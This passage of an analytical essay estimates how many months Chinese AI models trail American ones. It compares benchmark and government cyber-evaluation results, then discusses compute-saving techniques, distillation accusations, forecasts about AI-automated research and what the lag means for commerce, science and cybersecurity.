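The gap was 31 points. The leaders had gained about 10 points a month since September, so the lag was about three months. At 20 points a month, the same gap would have been a lag of about a month and a half. The lag can therefore shrink because the leaders sped up, even if the follower came no closer.

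The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the lag was only 52 days then. On a separate Artificial Analysis index, the model started three points behind the leader. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

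Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March. It used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The top ratings are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters preferred the American model about 56% of the time. These votes are a poor measure of how the models compare on difficult work, because most people's everyday questions don't need the best model.

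### Why one model gets several different lags

Three sets of estimates give very different lags for the same models. Two come from government bodies that run their own tests, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. The third, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, relies on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

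| Chinese model | Test | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | CAISI, all subjects | – | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| | CAISI and AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
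| | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| | AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

One reason for the differences is that some tests are public. Their questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. CAISI keeps one of its software tests, PortBench, private. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2's developer, Zhipu, had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. On a public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly more than Opus 4.8. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares 17 tests and finds the same pattern, with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

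Easy tests also hide differences. On CAISI's mathematics tests, nearly every recent model scores over 95%, so even a much better model could gain only a few points. To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI estimates an ability score for each model, using a scale on which

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400).

If a model solves half of the tasks at some level of difficulty, a model 400 points stronger solves about 91% of them, or ten for every one it fails. Tasks that every model solves barely affect this comparison, so the hard ones matter most.

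Chinese models also tend to fall further behind on long tasks. AISI's simulated attacks on a company's network require dozens of steps, and a model that can perform each skill separately may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs.

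CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result, but its methods don't look slanted against China. It used a special prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it did not try to maximize their performance.

Most of these comparisons are also between open-weight and closed models, not strictly between Chinese and American ones. Chinese companies have closed models too, and a strong one would shorten China's lag behind the US without changing how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

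### Models that the public cannot use

Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between what the laboratories have internally is

public lag + American release delay − Chinese release delay.

If an American lab waits three months to release a finished model and a Chinese lab waits one, a three-month gap between their releases means the Chinese lab is really five months behind. The American government's new pre-release access period could lengthen the American delay, which would make China look closer without changing what either side can build.

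Public rankings can understate what the best models can do, because they leave out models that aren't publicly available. From April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it scored 57%, while the best public model in the comparison scored 41%. Outsiders rarely get to test such restricted models, so nobody knows how far ahead of public models they usually are.

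### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. DeepSeek's R1 ended that impression in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek released it 130 days after an American model had reached the same level on Raschka's measure.

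R1 was much better at exam questions than at practical work. In later tests by CAISI, R1 scored 87.5% on a broad knowledge test, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released about seven months after R1, scored 89.8%. But R1 solved only 25% of a set of real software problems, while GPT-5 solved 63%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, solved 56%, so Chinese developers closed most of that gap within a year.

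Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". By Raschka's measure, it is 95 days behind. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

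In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulations, which put it four to five months behind.

Whether the gap has shrunk since R1 depends on the measure. By Raschka's estimate, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. AISI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026, and thinks it has broadly held since then. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap grew slightly, from an average of three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026. The LessWrong comparison of 17 tests found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

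On balance, Chinese models have stayed between three and nine months behind American ones, though the gap has narrowed somewhat in cybersecurity. That is still a strong result for China, because American models improved enormously over the same period and Chinese models had to improve about as fast to keep up.

The lag is also shorter than differences in compute would predict. Under the hypothetical growth rates used earlier, a follower with a seventh of the leaders' compute would be about 13 months behind. An eight-month lag would require the yearly growth in frontier costs multiplied by the yearly gain in efficiency to be about 18, rather than six. A three-month lag would require it to be about 2,400, which is far too high to be plausible. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so the difference in training compute may be smaller than sevenfold. Even so, Chinese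 laboratories must be getting part of their progress from work that others have already paid for.

### How laboratories follow with less compute

A follower saves most by avoiding failed experiments, which it can do even if it knows only roughly what the leader did. Chinese labs also share a good deal with one another by publishing their work. For example, Moonshot released K3 with a 47-page technical report, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

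DeepSeek developed a version of a method called sparse attention, and Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, adapted it for GLM-5.2, which allowed the model to handle longer documents (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). A standard language model compares each token in a document with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token only with the earlier ones most likely to matter. At the end of a 100,000-token document, a model that picks 2,000 tokens makes a fiftieth of the comparisons, not counting the computation needed to choose them.

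Many models also save compute with a mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into sections, called experts, and the model learns to send each token to only a few of them. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to BD Brain Drip. Each parameter used requires about two calculations, so the model does about 80 billion calculations per token instead of almost 1.5 trillion. It still has to keep all 744 billion parameters in memory, which is a problem for laboratories short of advanced memory chips. American developers use the same design, so it lowers everybody's costs and does not by itself help China catch up.

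Specialised training probably helps followers more. The main training run produces a base model, which developers then improve in a second stage called post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and training strengthens whatever led to success. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3, announced two months after GLM-5.2, uses the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted by SemiAnalysis). Kimi K3.1 Pro also builds on its predecessor's base. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot gave the model far more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task.

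A laboratory with few chips can therefore focus on improving an existing model at coding and other work that customers pay for, instead of training a new one from scratch. The results can be uneven. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known software flaws, but trailed both at exploiting them (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Post-training may also improve an old base model only so far, and building a new one requires another large training run.

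Talent seems to be less of a problem than chips. Liang blames China's lag on a shortage of computing power, not of good researchers. Wang says American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and far more compute. If he is right, the chip shortage also drives researchers away from China, and part of America's apparent advantage in talent would disappear if Chinese laboratories had more chips.

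### What distillation contributes

Distillation saves work because the weaker model can learn from good solutions that the stronger model's developer has already paid to find, instead of discovering them by trial and error. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. After Moonshot released K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

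DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, published in Nature in 2025, that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. That explanation covers R1 but not the later accusations. Xi Jinping's call in July for "openness" in AI development neither admitted nor denied the accusations.

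Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much distillation contributes. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 base model. That is too little to replace the first stage of training, but it could matter a lot in post-training, which uses much less data and depends more on its quality.

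The Decoder suggests that K3's weak cyber results support the accusations. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would get few good examples. But Moonshot may have trained K3 less on such tasks, and K3.1 Pro improved a great deal within a few months.

GLM-5.3 is some evidence that followers can keep up without copying the best model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compares GLM-5.3's cyber abilities with those of Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, could still have learned from weaker or later American models.

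tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the size of the gap matters less than where Chinese ability comes from. They separate what China produces itself, with its own chips, researchers and data, from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If American laboratories slowed down, a China that relied mainly on its own work would catch up, while one that relied mainly on American models would slow down too. A lag of six months is compatible with either.

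### Will following stay cheap?

One forecast is that Chinese models will stay a few months behind American ones for years. Ideas spread through papers, open weights and researchers who change jobs, and a leading company cannot sell a model without showing everyone what it can do. The best evidence for this forecast is that the lag has held steady since early 2025, even though the gap in compute has widened.

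The other forecast is that the American lead will grow because AI will do more of the research. A laboratory with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas, which produces a better model and speeds up the next round of research. Human researchers spread ideas between companies when they change jobs or publish, but AI researchers do neither unless their owner allows it.

This forecast could still be right even if the lag held steady. Suppose a follower starts six months behind. AI then doubles the leader's speed, while the follower, with weaker models and fewer chips, becomes only one and a half times as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes what used to be 24 months of progress and the follower makes 18. The gap in ability doubles, from six months of progress at the old speed to 12. But the leader passed the follower's current level six months ago, so the measured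 lag is still six months. It would rise only in the second year, to nine months. Gaps in ability on difficult private tests should therefore give an earlier warning than lags in months. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap went from 7 points to 8, too small a change to show much.

The second forecast has some support, since American laboratories already use their models to build new ones. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. Companies that give away their weights see less of that feedback. Lambert considers the long-run outcome "more of an economics question rather than an ability one", because developers need real revenue to attract more investment.

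But Chinese laboratories can automate research too, using their own models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that AI researchers Lambert knows were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly because of its speed. At its launch, GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model by training it. This is only a narrow part of AI research, and doing it well does not make up for having too few chips to run large experiments.

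The first forecast fits the record so far. The second depends on AI taking over most of the research from people, a change that may have only just begun. Chips would then matter much more, because the number of good researchers a laboratory has would depend on its chips. While people still do most of the research, a laboratory short of chips can partly make up for it with clever engineers.

### What a few months are worth

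In commerce, a lag of a few months often matters little. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, one investor predicts that open-weight models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Customers can save money by waiting. In AISI's tests, on cyber tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

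The remaining 5% may bring in much of the profit. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". But a follower that gets close enough can charge more. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot no longer competes only on very low prices.

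In science, the harm from using an older model depends on whether being first matters. A biologist who uses AI to analyse experiments loses little by working with a model that is a few months old, but a company racing to patent a drug could lose the patent to a competitor that used a better model to find the molecule three months earlier. Scientists with the leading model may also solve newly solvable problems before others can try them. But once they publish a result, Chinese laboratories can build on it, so China's scientific knowledge need not lag as far behind as its models.

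A lag of months matters most in cybersecurity, because defenders need to fix flaws before attackers use them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. While only Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. By September, about five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3 as similar in kind to it.

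During those months, China faces the "one-way transparency" that Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 described. Open weights then give everyone the ability at once, including criminals who might attack Chinese systems. Moonshot seems to have taken this risk seriously, since it said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. If more Chinese laboratories do the same, their open models may fall further behind in cybersecurity, even where their developers know how to keep up.
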